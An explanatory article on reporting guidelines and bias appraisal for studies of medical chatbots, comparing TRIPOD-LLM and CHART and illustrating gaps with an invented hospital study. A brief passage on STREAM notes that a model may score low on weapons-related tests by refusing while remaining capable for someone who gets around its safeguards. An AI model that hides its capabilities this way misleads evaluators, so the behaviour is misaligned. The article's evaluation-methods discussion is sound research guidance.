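
### How experts make a reporting guideline

The EQUATOR Network, an international group that promotes accurate reporting of health research, keeps a library of guidelines and a framework for developing them. Developers typically review published studies to see what authors leave out, draft a long list of candidate items and ask a wide range of experts to vote on it. The vote is usually a Delphi survey, in which experts rate every item separately, see how the others voted and rate the items again. A smaller panel meets to settle the final list.

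CHART followed all of these steps. For *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) screened 7,752 studies and found 137 that had tested chatbots on health advice, all published within a year of ChatGPT's release. Fewer than 40% gave details such as the date the researchers questioned the chatbot or the number of prompts (the texts they typed into it). This review produced 120 candidate items. The developers invited 1,043 people to vote, and 531 completed both rounds. A panel of 48, including four patient partners, spent 12 hours over three meetings reducing the list to 12 items with 39 subitems. Finally, researchers who had written earlier chatbot studies tried the draft on published papers, which led to small changes in wording and order.

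TRIPOD-LLM took much less time to develop. In *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) report inviting 56 people to their Delphi survey, which 26 completed. At least 14 of the 26 were from North America, and 20 worked mainly in AI or a related field. The paper describes only one round of voting. The panel held its consensus meetings on 22 and 24 April 2024, the first of them a day before the survey closed. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that this speed may have limited the breadth of input, but they wanted to give researchers guidance quickly.

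CHART's Delphi survey of 531 people protects better against the habits of one professional group than TRIPOD-LLM's survey of 26. But a Delphi survey only measures what experts agree on, so a larger one doesn't guarantee a more complete checklist. For example, CHART has no items on how well graders agree with each other, although TRIPOD-LLM does.

### TRIPOD-LLM

The original TRIPOD guideline, from 2015, was for studies of models that predict a patient's diagnosis or future health. TRIPOD-LLM appeared in January 2025 and has 19 items with 50 subitems, of which 14 items and 32 subitems apply to every study. Because studies of language models vary so much, researchers choose their research design and the model's task, and a website then shows them the items that apply.

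There are four research designs: building a new model, studying methods, evaluating an existing model, and evaluating a model in a healthcare setting. The hospital's test of 1,000 questions evaluates an existing model. If nurses used the chatbot during their shifts and researchers studied the effect, that would be an evaluation in a healthcare setting.

These are the items that matter most for an evaluation study:

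| Item | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| 5c | Dates of the oldest and newest text used to develop the model and to evaluate it |
| 6a | The model's name, version and last date of training |
| 6b | How its developers built and trained it (new models and methods research only) |
| 6c | How the model produced its text, including prompts, consistency and settings |
| 7a | Measures of the output's quality, including errors compared with a gold standard |
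| 7b | Whether those measures matter for the intended use and, where applicable, how well they match human judgement |
| 7c | The outcome, how the researchers calculated it, and the date on which they ran a closed model |
| 7d | For subjective judgements, the assessors' qualifications, instructions, relevant demographics and agreement |
| 7e | How the researchers compared the model with other models, people or benchmarks |
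| 8a | Instructions for labelling the data, with examples |
| 8b | The number of labellers, the share of data that more than one person labelled, and their agreement |
| 8c | The labellers' background, or the characteristics of any model that did the labelling |
| 17 | Results on the pre-specified measures, from human evaluation, or both |

Items 5c and 6a help readers judge whether the model could have seen the test questions in training. A model whose training ended in January 2026 can't have seen questions that nurses asked between March and June of that year, but it may well have seen questions from a 2019 exam. Developers of commercial models don't always disclose training dates. Researchers can then state that the information is unavailable, which satisfies the guideline, but readers still don't know whether the model could have seen the questions.

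The settings in item 6c include temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. A model tested at a low temperature may give more consistent answers than nurses would get from it at a higher one.

Item 7b comes closest to addressing construct validity. If the hospital scored answers by their similarity to a reference text, its authors would have to explain why similarity matters to a nurse who needs a safe dose, and report how well the scores match pharmacists' judgements. But the item asks for that comparison only "where applicable", so authors can easily skip it.

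Items 7d and 8b cover agreement but don't specify a statistic, so authors could satisfy the guideline by reporting whichever of kappa and Gwet's AC1 is higher.

Some gaps arise because the guideline applies certain items only to certain study designs. Authors have to say whether they wrote a protocol or registered the study only if they evaluated the model in a healthcare setting. The hospital could therefore comply fully when reporting its 1,000 questions without revealing whether it had planned the analysis beforehand. Item 17 refers to "pre-specified" measures, but without a protocol readers can't check whether the measures were chosen in advance.

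The items to report also depend on which task authors select. Item 7a, on types of error, applies to long-form question answering but not to conversational agents, although a medication chatbot fits both categories. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, and they tell authors to report the items for every task that applies. Authors who selected only "conversational agent" would miss item 7a.

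### CHART

CHART covers studies in which researchers put questions to a generative AI chatbot and evaluate the responses. It appeared in August 2025, and its entry in EQUATOR's library lists six journals that published it simultaneously. Items 3 to 10 cover the methods and results. A companion article in the *BMJ*, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), explains the reason for each subitem.

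**Item 3** covers the name, version and latest update of both the chatbot (such as ChatGPT) and the model behind it (such as GPT-4o), and whether each is open-source or proprietary. The software around a model can affect its answers, so the model's name alone doesn't identify what the researchers tested. Companies may also update a product without changing its name.

**Item 4** covers whether the researchers used a model as released or altered it. If the hospital's vendor had connected the chatbot to a drug database, authors might struggle to classify it, because the glossary puts models that look up documents under "tuned", while the *BMJ* article gives this technique as an example of how to make a "fine-tuned" model. Authors would do better to describe the alteration than to rely on either label.

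**Item 5** covers where the prompts came from, who developed them, whether patients took part, and how the prompts changed. Authors should also publish the prompts in full. The changes matter because researchers sometimes reword questions until a chatbot answers them well. If the hospital did this and scored only the final wording, its 83% would be higher than nurses could expect from their first attempts.

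**Item 6** covers how, when and where the researchers questioned the chatbot, whether each prompt had its own chat, and the full text of every response. Separate chats matter because earlier messages can influence later answers, and location matters because recommended treatments differ between countries. Publishing the responses may be the most useful step, since other researchers can then regrade them against a better reference standard or rate a different sample for harm.

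Item 7 covers the reference standard, the grading process, the number and background of the graders, any patient involvement, and whether graders knew which chatbot they were judging. The *BMJ* article treats evidence-based clinical guidelines as the most important source for a reference standard but also accepts textbooks and the researchers' own opinions. It advises authors to decide in advance how to grade vague answers, such as one that calls a screening test "reasonable" without recommending it.

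Graders' expertise can cause problems. For example, two surgeons grading a chatbot's answers against a published guideline may mark an answer right because it matches their own practice. The *BMJ* article suggests that readers look for grades that depart from the guideline.

**Item 8** covers how authors chose the sample size. According to the *BMJ* article, they should use a statistical calculation if possible and state its assumptions. In practice, a much weaker explanation can be enough. *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, a 2026 study that followed CHART where its records allowed, used 15 search queries about a tight foreskin. The paper states that the queries came from Google Trends and that there was no power calculation. It also warns that its statistical results apply only to those 15 queries, which is more useful to readers than a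 calculation with doubtful assumptions.

Item 9 covers the statistical methods, the performance measures, and "any evaluation" of whether the chatbot gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Researchers can choose their own measures as long as they justify them.

**Item 10** covers how often responses matched the reference standard, how the other responses differed from it, and how harmful, biased or misleading responses were assessed. The *BMJ* article adds that authors should always give a confidence interval, which the checklist doesn't mention.

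### An invented study that complies

The *BMJ* article includes sample text for a made-up study of ChatGPT's advice on appendicitis. The article notes that the text shows how to use the checklist and isn't a model of good methods. The example is helpful because it shows how weak a study can be and still complete most of the items.

The imaginary researchers did not hide the chatbot's identity from the graders or test whether its answers were reproducible. They wanted at least 60 responses because an earlier study of gallbladder disease had used 121. They reported that the chatbot advised correctly in 58 of 60 cases but gave no confidence interval. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 89% to 99%, so the chatbot's error rate could be anywhere from about one case in a hundred to one in nine.

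The entries on harm contradict each other. According to the entry for item 10b, the chatbot wrongly recommended against surgery in two cases, and two outside surgeons thought that one of these responses could have caused considerable harm. According to the entry for item 10c, the researchers "did not detect" any responses that might lead to harm. An editor who checked only that both entries were present would miss the contradiction.

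### What the guidelines leave open

| | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART | What authors can still leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Sources, reasons for using them, and reasons for omitting data (5a, 5e) | Sources and full prompts (5ai, 5b) | How they chose the test questions from a larger pool |
| Reference standard | Definition of the outcome and instructions for labelling (7c, 8a) | Definition of the "ground truth" (7a) | How many of its answers are wrong or disputed |
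| Grader agreement | Agreement between assessors and between labellers (7d, 8b) | No item | Whether graders' errors lean in one direction |
| Blinding | No item | Whether graders knew the chatbot's identity (7biii) | Whether the blinding worked |
| Sample size | Numbers, when using patient data (16b, 16d) | How authors decided it (8) | Whether the questions are independent |
| Repeated runs | Consistency of outputs, as relevant (6c, 7a) | Any test of reproducibility (9a) | How often individual answers changed |
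| Harm | No item | Assessment of harmful responses (10c) | Which answers they rated, and how they chose them |

The *BMJ* article mentions measuring agreement as one way to show that blinding worked, but no CHART item covers agreement itself. Neither guideline has a separate item on validating a model grader. Under TRIPOD-LLM, authors should describe any model that labelled data, and CHART's flow diagram has a space for the number of automated graders. Authors could provide both without checking any of the model's marks against an expert's.

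The gap in harm reporting matters most, because a harm rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. The *BMJ* article is more demanding than the checklist, saying that authors should describe how they identified and evaluated harmful responses in enough detail for someone to repeat the work. A careful author would take this to include how the answers were chosen for rating, but the article never mentions that choice. It suggests reporting the percentage of responses flagged as harmful, without specifying whether that is a percentage of all responses, of the wrong ones or of the few that someone rated.

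It also suggests tests with high-risk questions and red teaming, in which people or models try to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Authors could follow item 10c and still report a percentage from such a test next to a rate from ordinary questions as if the two were comparable.

The study that rated only 20 preselected Bing answers for harm would satisfy item 10c, as would a study that rated every answer. *Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice* followed CHART and rated every answer. It presented 36 simulated patients with cirrhosis, a serious liver disease, to four models. Three reviewers independently assessed all 144 responses without knowing which model had written them. Harm was one of the outcomes, so readers know that the harm rate is a percentage of all 144.

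One more subitem could close most of the gap: "State how many responses were eligible for harm rating, how many were rated, and how they were chosen." Until the developers add a subitem like this, authors can volunteer the information and peer reviewers can ask for it.

### Randomised trials and updates

CHART does not apply to randomised trials or to studies that follow patients over time. If the hospital gave the chatbot to nurses on randomly chosen wards, Huo and colleagues would advise it to report the details of the chatbot using CHART and the rest using CONSORT, the standard guideline for trials. If the study followed patients without randomising them, the hospital would use CHART with STROBE, the guideline for observational research. The developers plan versions of CHART for these designs.

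Both guidelines are supposed to change as the technology does. CHART's steering group planned to meet every six months until 2026 and to review that schedule by the end of that year. A separate panel of 14 experts considers proposed changes, which need at least 90% agreement. The TRIPOD-LLM panel planned to meet every three months and can revise, merge, split or retire items.

Neither guideline seems to have been formally revised by December 2026. EQUATOR's entries for CHART and TRIPOD-LLM list no revisions, and *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*, a checklist attached to a 2026 paper, is the original version. New versions of TRIPOD-LLM would appear on the guideline's website, so authors should check there before they start.

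TRIPOD-LLM and CHART will probably need some changes. Both were designed mainly for models that read and write text, and Huo and colleagues warn that CHART may not fully apply to models that also handle images. For example, a nurse can now photograph a drug chart and ask a chatbot about it, but researchers studying this use would have to decide for themselves what to report about the photographs.

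### The hospital's study, reported twice

The table below shows how the hospital might complete the central CHART items. All the details are invented.

| Item | Reported poorly | Reported well |
|---|---|---|
| 3a. Chatbot and model | We used the hospital's AI chatbot. | We tested WardChat 2.3, updated on 4 May 2026. Its vendor kept the underlying model at the 12 March version throughout. |
| 5ai. Source of prompts | Questions came from the pharmacy's phone log. | We drew 1,100 of the log's 20,000 questions at random, excluded 100 that were not about medication, and kept the nurses' wording. |
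| 6b, 6c. Queries | We questioned the chatbot in early summer. | We asked each question in a new chat in Leeds, UK, from 1 to 3 June 2026. |
| 7a. Reference standard | Answers had to follow hospital guidelines. | Two pharmacists wrote answers from the April 2026 medication guideline. We list the 40 questions on which they first disagreed. |
| 7b, 7bi. Grading | Experts graded the answers. | A language model graded all 1,000 answers. Two ward pharmacists independently graded a random 200 without seeing its marks, and we report their agreement. |
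| 7biii. Blinding | Graders were not blinded. | We removed the chatbot's name and disclaimers, and mixed in 50 answers written by pharmacists. |
| 8. Sample size | We chose 1,000 questions for convenience. | If the chatbot scored about 80%, 1,000 independent questions would give a margin of error of about 2.5 points. |
| 9a. Reproducibility | We did not repeat any questions. | We ran all the questions five times. The first run is our main result, and a supplement shows which answers changed. |
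| 10a. Accuracy | The chatbot was 83% accurate. | The model grader passed 830 of 1,000 answers. Corrected for grading errors, accuracy was 84% (95% interval 78% to 90%). |
| 10b. Types of error | The remaining answers contained errors. | We sorted the 170 failed answers into wrong doses, missing warnings and other errors, and give a count for each. |
| 10c. Harm | Pharmacists judged 20% of the errors severe. | Pharmacists rated a random 85 of the 170 failed answers and 83 of the 830 passed ones. They found 17 and 1 severe errors, a weighted rate of 4.4% of all answers (95% interval roughly 3% to 9%). |

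Several of the poor entries satisfy CHART. "Graders were not blinded" is a complete answer to item 7biii, and "We did not repeat any questions" is an acceptable answer to item 9a. The clearest failures are the missing version number, dates, city and number of graders. The hospital could fix all of these in an afternoon without repeating any of the work.

Some of the good entries go beyond CHART, which has no item that specifically covers the random draw from the log, the agreement between the pharmacists, or the weighting of the harm ratings. Authors who want to report a study this well can start with CHART and add items 7d and 8b from TRIPOD-LLM.

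### Guidelines for other medical studies

MI-CLEAR-LLM is a shorter checklist for studies of how accurately a model performs a clinical task. It covers the model's identity, how the researchers handled randomness, the exact prompts and how they used and refined them, and whether the test data are independent of the training data. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, December 2025) is an updated version. Even a short list is useful because authors often omit basic details. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that only 27.6% of 246 radiology studies gave the exact version of the model.

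Other guidelines cover later stages of research. DECIDE-AI covers early clinical evaluations of AI that supports decisions, such as a study in which ten nurses try the chatbot on one ward so that researchers can find practical problems. CONSORT-AI would apply to a randomised trial of the chatbot.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* is a more specialised checklist for medical summaries, created because its developers felt that TRIPOD-LLM and other guidelines didn't adequately cover summarisation. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Kocak (2026) introduced REFINE, a more general consensus standard for medical research on language models and other large general-purpose models, including those that interpret scans. With so many checklists, authors could pick the least demanding. Journals can prevent this by naming the one they expect for each type of study.

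### Science and developers' own reports

CHART seems to have no equivalent for scientific questions in general. The closest is STREAM, which covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. AI companies often publish results from such tests when they release a model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed the standard in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They also provide a three-page template.

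Developers who follow STREAM describe the dangerous ability a test is meant to measure, how they built and graded the test, and which version of the model they used. They also report how people performed on the same questions and how the results affected their view of the risk. CHART has no equivalent of that last item, since researchers who test a medical chatbot usually don't decide whether to release it.

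STREAM also covers how hard the developers tried to get the model's best performance. The main worry in medicine is a score that is too high, but in weapons research a score that is too low is more dangerous. A model might score zero because it refuses to answer questions about nerve agents, even though it could answer them for someone who got around its safeguards. Readers therefore need to know whether the developers tested the model with its safeguards switched off.

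In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of broader guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It applies to any subject that can be tested with automated benchmarks, which software or another model can score without human graders. The guidance is voluntary and covers how to choose a benchmark for a stated purpose, run it, and analyse and report the results. TRIPOD-LLM and CHART address the write-up but leave the conduct of a study to researchers.

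### Law

Law doesn't seem to have a consensus reporting guideline for evaluations of language models. EQUATOR covers only health research, and legal researchers have no similar network that could organise a Delphi survey and persuade journals to adopt the resulting guideline. Researchers therefore decide for themselves what to report in each study.

For its two legal studies from 2025, Vals AI disclosed who supplied the questions, how the lawyers' scores compared with those of the AI products and, in the legal research study, how much accuracy, sources and clarity counted towards the total. It also said that taking part was voluntary and that vendors could withdraw from the February study.

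That openness lets readers see that the published results are incomplete, but not what the withdrawn scores were. Clinical trial reporting offers a partial solution. Under CONSORT, researchers report how many patients entered a trial and how many dropped out at each stage. A legal study could likewise list which products were invited, tested, withdrawn and published, and state whether each vendor that withdrew had seen its scores first.

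CHART wouldn't fill this gap if legal researchers used it. Its flow diagram starts with the chatbots under evaluation, so it has nowhere to record products whose vendors refused to take part. It would have left out the Westlaw tool that Magesh and colleagues couldn't at first access.

Readers also couldn't use CHART's item on the date and place of queries to determine which date and jurisdiction a legal answer key applies to, because a lawyer in London may ask about Texas law as it stood in 2023.

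## Judging whether a well-reported study is sound

Authors can report every item on the CHART checklist and still have run a poor study. Huo and colleagues write in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* that complete reporting "facilitates critical appraisal", but readers still have to judge whether the study is sound.

### A tool for rating risk of bias

Ye, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) introduced AQAT:RoB in *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*. They describe it as the first risk-of-bias tool for studies in which people judge a language model's answers to medical questions. An appraiser rates nine possible sources of bias, grouped into five domains, as low, high or unclear risk.

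| Domain | Source of bias | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Source | Researchers write the questions for a chatbot meant for patients |
| | Selection | They take only the short questions from a longer list |
| | Manipulation | They correct patients' spelling or split up a complicated message |
| Reference answers | Source | The answers are more or less thorough than a practising doctor's would be |
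| | Selection | Researchers keep only the valid answers written in a certain tone |
| Model answers | Selection | They generate several answers to each question and judge only the best |
| Evaluators | Selection | Doctors rate how empathetic an answer would seem to patients |
| | Blinding | Evaluators know which answers came from a model |
| Outcomes | Performance measures | Researchers choose the measures after seeing the results |

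Appraisers use "unclear" when a study omits or only partly reports its methods. Ye and colleagues let users decide how to combine the nine ratings, but expect that one high-risk rating will usually make the whole study high risk.

A low risk of bias on this tool doesn't mean the evidence is strong. A study with only four questions could get nine low-risk ratings, which is defensible because a small sample makes a result imprecise rather than biased. The tool is also designed for human evaluators. If a language model did most of the grading, as in the hospital's study, an appraiser would have to assess the model's grading errors separately.

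### How well appraisers agree

Ye and colleagues drafted the tool after reviewing earlier studies and existing risk-of-bias tools. In May 2025, 19 panellists, including eight clinicians, eight computer scientists and two patient partners, rated the draft items. Sixteen people then attended an online meeting, where all had to agree on each item.

Four physicians tested the resulting tool on 16 studies chosen at random from 319. Two of them rated each study independently, without training in the tool. They agreed on 86.1% of ratings (124 of 144, at nine ratings per study), with a kappa of 0.70.

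Agreement was highest on how researchers had selected the questions (15 of 16 studies, kappa 0.86) and lowest on how they had selected the model's answers (11 of 16, kappa 0.30). Ye and colleagues call the answer-selection item experimental. The low agreement on it is unfortunate, because an appraiser would use this item to record that researchers had rated only some of the answers, as in the study that rated 20 preselected Bing answers for harm.

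The 86.1% was recalculated after the panel voted, following peer review, to make reporting and conflicts of interest "additional considerations" without ratings. The tested version had rated both, and agreement across all its items was 82.8%, with a kappa of 0.63. If that version had 12 items, as the first draft did, the physicians had agreed on only about 35 of the 48 dropped ratings. The panel had a sensible reason for the change, since a conflict of interest may lead to bias but isn't itself a way of distorting a result. Both versions passed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. But an appraiser must now remember to consider separately whether a vendor tested its own product.

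Sixteen studies is a small sample. Even if all 144 ratings were independent, the 95% interval for the overall kappa would run from about 0.58 to 0.82. The true agreement behind the kappa of 0.30 could be anywhere from chance to very good.

The pilot also tested only reliability. To test validity, researchers could check whether studies rated high risk tend to get different results from low-risk studies of the same question. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet compared the ratings with any outside standard. Most of their experts came from Alberta, all the test studies were in English, and nobody has validated the tool outside medicine. A lawyer could use most of the table above, but would also need to check the date and jurisdiction of the reference answers.

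### What authors leave out

Appraisers depend on what authors report, and reviews of published studies show large gaps in that reporting. Suh and colleagues checked 246 studies of language models in radiology published between November 2022 and December 2024. They compared studies published before and after 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared as a preprint.

| Detail reported | All 246 studies | Before (124) | After (122) |
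|---|---|---|---|
| Model's name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exact version | 27.6% | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Date of access | 35.8% | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Number of attempts per question | 22.8% | 27.4% | 18.0% |
| Temperature or similar settings | 16.7% | 13.7% | 19.4% |

Only the fall in reporting of full prompts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It fell partly because more authors gave examples of their prompts instead of the full set. If we count examples too, the share fell less, from 77% to 70%.

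These figures don't show that TRIPOD-LLM failed, because the later period lasted just over five months and many of the papers published in it must have been written before their authors could have read the guideline. Suh and colleagues make a similar point about the delay between submission and publication. Their review is more useful as a baseline for judging later studies.

Among the missing details, the number of attempts matters most for risk of bias. In total, 77% of these studies don't report how many times each question was asked, so readers can't rule out that it was asked several times and only the best answer was kept.

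In *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, Unger, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used TRIPOD-LLM to check 23 studies about kidney disease. Most authors described the background and objectives adequately, but they often left out details of the data and prompts and seldom shared code. These results are also a baseline, because the reviewers searched for studies four days before the TRIPOD-LLM preprint appeared. Their summary table lists the number of questions as unspecified for two studies and as only four for a third.

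### Verdicts from borrowed tools

Before AQAT:RoB, reviewers had to borrow risk-of-bias tools from other fields. In *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) assessed 168 studies with the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, which is for non-randomised studies that compare groups of people. According to Ye and colleagues, only 40 of the 168 studies (23.8%) had a low overall risk of bias, and the reviewers acknowledged that the scale had limited relevance.

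Other reviewers have reached much more favourable verdicts with other tools. *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations* used QUADAS-2, a tool for studies of diagnostic tests, and rated most studies at low risk in every domain. *Large Language Model Applications for Health Information Extraction in Oncology* used ROBINS-I, a tool for non-randomised studies of treatments, and rated 9 of 24 studies at low risk, 15 at moderate risk and none at high risk. Agreement between its raters was only moderate (kappa 0.43).

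The reviews covered different kinds of study, so the tools alone don't explain the different verdicts. For instance, licensing exams have official answer keys, which should help exam studies on any item about reference standards. But Ye and colleagues point out that QUADAS-2 has no domain for the choice of questions. An appraiser could therefore rate an exam study at low risk of bias throughout without considering whether exam questions resemble the ones doctors face, or whether the model had seen them in training.

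The 23.8% figure is therefore weak evidence about how many studies are sound. *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies*, a December 2025 review, found a wide variety of appraisal tools for medical AI but listed standards for assessing chatbot studies as future work.

### Whether guidelines improve reporting over time

TRIPOD-LLM and CHART are too new for a long-term test, but CONSORT, the guideline for randomised trials, dates from 1996. In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to check 21,041 trial reports against CONSORT. Human reviewers examined a sample of the model's judgements and found 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% wrong.

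The average share of CONSORT items reported rose from 27.3% in 1966–1990 to 33.9% in the 1990s and 57.0% in 2010–2024. CONSORT may explain some of the increase, but the study has no comparison group of journals or authors who ignored it. The first rise is also hard to attribute to CONSORT, which didn't exist for most of the 1990s, so reporting was probably already improving.

Authors have reported some items much more often than others. Across the whole period, 95.9% of articles explained the scientific background, but only 16.1% described how the researchers concealed upcoming treatment assignments. Concealment stops a doctor from steering a sicker patient away from one of the treatments, so readers need that detail to judge whether the comparison was fair. In the kidney and radiology reviews, too, authors reported the easy items but often omitted the ones that would help an appraiser.

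Srinivasan and colleagues checked only whether trial reports included each item, not whether it was done well. Even by that measure, the reports were missing over 40% of the items on average more than a decade after CONSORT was introduced. If chatbot studies follow the same course, CHART will take years to change what most authors report.

### Appraising a study that followed CHART

Yu, Huang and colleagues followed CHART in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (2026) and attached a completed checklist. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen the same 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease, once each. Five clinicians rated all 252 answers, and a majority judged 30 of the answers (11.9%) potentially unsafe.

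We could draw a narrow claim from this, that the six chatbots gave 30 unsafe answers to these 42 questions. We could also draw a broader one, that about 12% of the answers patients get from chatbots about this disease are unsafe. Yu and colleagues don't make the broader claim, but a hurried reader might. The risk of bias depends on which claim we are assessing, and reasonable ratings would be:

| Source of bias | Narrow claim | Broader claim |
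|---|---|---|
| Question source | Low | High |
| Question selection | Low | High |
| Question manipulation | Low | High |
| Reference answer source | Low | Low |
| Reference answer selection | Low | Low |
| Selection of model answers | Low | Low |
| Evaluator selection | Low for safety | Low for safety |
| Blinding | Unclear | Unclear |
| Performance measures | Unclear | Unclear |

Judging by the pilot, a second appraiser would probably disagree with about one rating in each column.

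The researchers collected 86 candidate questions from search trends, online forums, patient leaflets, guidelines and kidney specialists. No patient wrote, chose or ranked them. Two specialists reviewed them for clarity, relevance, coverage of the main topics and consistency with current guidelines, and 42 remained. The consistency requirement may have removed questions that guidelines don't settle, which a chatbot might answer with too much confidence.

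The researchers translated some of the questions into English from posts on Chinese forums. An expert translated them back into Chinese to check the meaning, but that can't show how the chatbots would have answered the original questions in Chinese.

The questions included no follow-up, which limits what the safety results can show. Doubao, for example, recommended limiting fluids to as little as 600–800 ml a day at one stage of the disease, without establishing how much urine the patient passed or whether the patient had heart failure. This was a failure, because the chatbot could have asked about these details or warned that the limit depends on them. But the study can't show how often patients who volunteered them would still get bad advice.

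The reference answers are one of the study's strengths. Before scoring began, the researchers listed the essential content and the important errors for each question, drawing mainly on four guidelines and consensus documents. They published the source for each question, so a kidney specialist who disagrees with a rating can look up its basis.

**Model answers.** The researchers rated the first complete answer to every question, so the 11.9% has a clear denominator, unlike a harm rate from a handpicked sample. Asking each question only once doesn't bias the result, but we can't tell whether the same chatbot would give the same unsafe answer if asked again.

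**Evaluators.** All five raters had relevant expertise and more than five years' experience in major hospitals. They trained together, practised on 30 answers to other questions, and then worked independently. They agreed very closely on safety (kappa 0.854), far more than the physicians who graded HealthBench answers. The training and the detailed reference standard probably helped, but raters with similar backgrounds may also agree because they miss the same errors.

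The same clinicians rated empathy. Ye and colleagues give almost exactly this example of a poor choice of evaluator, so the empathy scores deserve a high-risk rating. Gemini ranked first, which shows that these clinicians thought its answers sounded supportive but doesn't show that patients would think so.

The researchers replaced the chatbots' names with codes but kept the wording and links unchanged. In the methods section, they don't report whether they checked if the raters could guess the source, or whether any raters were also authors.

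Yu and colleagues describe safety as their prespecified primary outcome, but the methods section doesn't cite a registered protocol, so readers can't check that it was prespecified. The measure is also coarse, since "potentially unsafe" covers everything from a missing side effect to the fluid limit. Two kidney specialists later described the severity of the 30 answers as low, low-to-moderate or moderate. The article mentions no higher category, so it may be that no answer was worse than moderate, or that the scale stopped there.

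### Separating reporting gaps from design limits

Yu and colleagues could close some of the gaps with a few sentences, for example by saying whether any raters were authors and whether a dated protocol exists. They couldn't close others, because Doubao displayed no version number and DeepSeek didn't disclose which variant of its model had answered.

Fixing the design limits would take new work. Asking every question five times would produce 1,260 answers, and having all five clinicians rate each one would raise the number of assessments from 1,260 to 6,300. More questions would also make the estimated rates of unsafe answers more precise. ChatGPT had the fewest unsafe answers (3 of 42) and Doubao the most (7 of 42), but the 95% intervals are wide, at about 2% to 19% and 8% to 31%. Yu and colleagues rightly say that the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the chatbots are equally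 safe.

Full reporting also lets readers answer questions that the article doesn't address. The 30 unsafe answers could have come from as few as seven questions or as many as 30. If they came from seven, developers could concentrate on a few weak topics, while 30 would suggest a more general problem. The main text doesn't say how many questions there were, but the supplement describes every unsafe answer, so a reader could count them.

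### Similar studies with different checks

Two other studies show how much design can vary when reporting is similar. Both followed CHART, used the same five chatbots in July 2026, and shared several authors. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, asked 15 questions about rectal prolapse, in which part of the bowel slips out of place. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in a study with the same main title, asked 12 questions about irritable bowel syndrome.

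Both teams scored the answers with four general instruments for judging health information, which cover qualities such as completeness, presentation and whether a text names its sources. Only the rectal prolapse team also checked each answer against clinical guidelines. They found no harmful recommendations in the 75 answers. They had specified essential safety information for 50 of the answers, and 6 of those left some of it out. Five of the six were among DeepSeek's ten answers in that group.

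The Global Quality Score, one of the general instruments, did not detect this. DeepSeek's median score was 4 out of 5, the same as every other chatbot's. Every chatbot in the irritable bowel study also had a median of 4, but that study didn't check the answers against a guideline, so we can't tell whether any of them left out something important. Both titles say the studies assess "reliability", but only one study tested whether the medical advice was right.

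However, the irritable bowel study has the better statistics. It compared the chatbots question by question, while the rectal prolapse study analysed most of its scores as if each chatbot had answered a separate set of questions. Readers can spot both weaknesses because the papers describe their methods so fully.

### Whether checklists improve the studies themselves

Huo and colleagues hoped that CHART would promote "high methodological rigor" as well as clear reporting, and there is some evidence that it changes what researchers do. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, which tested answers to questions about lost vision, followed CHART's recommendations by recording model identifiers, test dates and prompts during the study. By contrast, *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information* could follow CHART only as far as existing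 records permitted. Researchers can avoid that problem with very little effort by reading the checklist before they start.

The checklist may also make authors more candid. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* states that it had no registered protocol and warns that its findings don't establish stable rankings, repeatable performance or real-world safety.

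Researchers may treat the checklist as a template for study design. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* describes its design as following CHART, and it has the same primary and secondary outcomes as the kidney study. *Performance of large language models in postoperative hip fracture rehabilitation counseling* also has 42 questions, which it put to five chatbots. Anyone could repeat this design for another disease in a few weeks. Each new paper could complete the checklist while asking every question only once and involving no patients, because CHART sets no minimum standard for either. "CHART-guided" in the abstract might reassure readers who don't know this.

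Both effects are probably real, but they apply to different parts of a study. A checklist can improve the parts that take little effort, such as saving the prompts or noting the date. It is much less likely to lead a team to recruit patients or pay clinicians to rate five times as many answers, especially when the team can complete the item by admitting the omission in a sentence. CHART would improve study design more if journals asked authors to justify such omissions as well as report them.

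None of the studies described here measures whether CHART has made research better or worse, but this would be fairly easy to test. The 319 studies from which Ye and colleagues drew their test sample all predate CHART. Appraisers could use AQAT:RoB to rate a random sample of them alongside a random sample of newer studies on similar topics. If the newer studies had fewer "unclear" ratings but just as many "high" ones, CHART would probably have improved the reporting but not the research itself.

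## What the results can show about safety in use

The hospital knows that its chatbot scored 83% and that about 4.4% of the answers contained a severe error, but it cannot decide from these figures whether patients will be safe if nurses use the chatbot.

### Six steps from a score to a safety claim

To treat the test as evidence about safety, the hospital has to assume that:

1. nurses will ask the kinds of questions the test contained
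2. they will use the version of the chatbot that the researchers tested
3. they will describe problems as fully, and read the replies as carefully, as the researchers did
4. the hospital can predict which answers they will act on
5. existing safeguards, such as the pharmacy's checks, will keep working
6. the mistakes that get through will do a known amount of harm.

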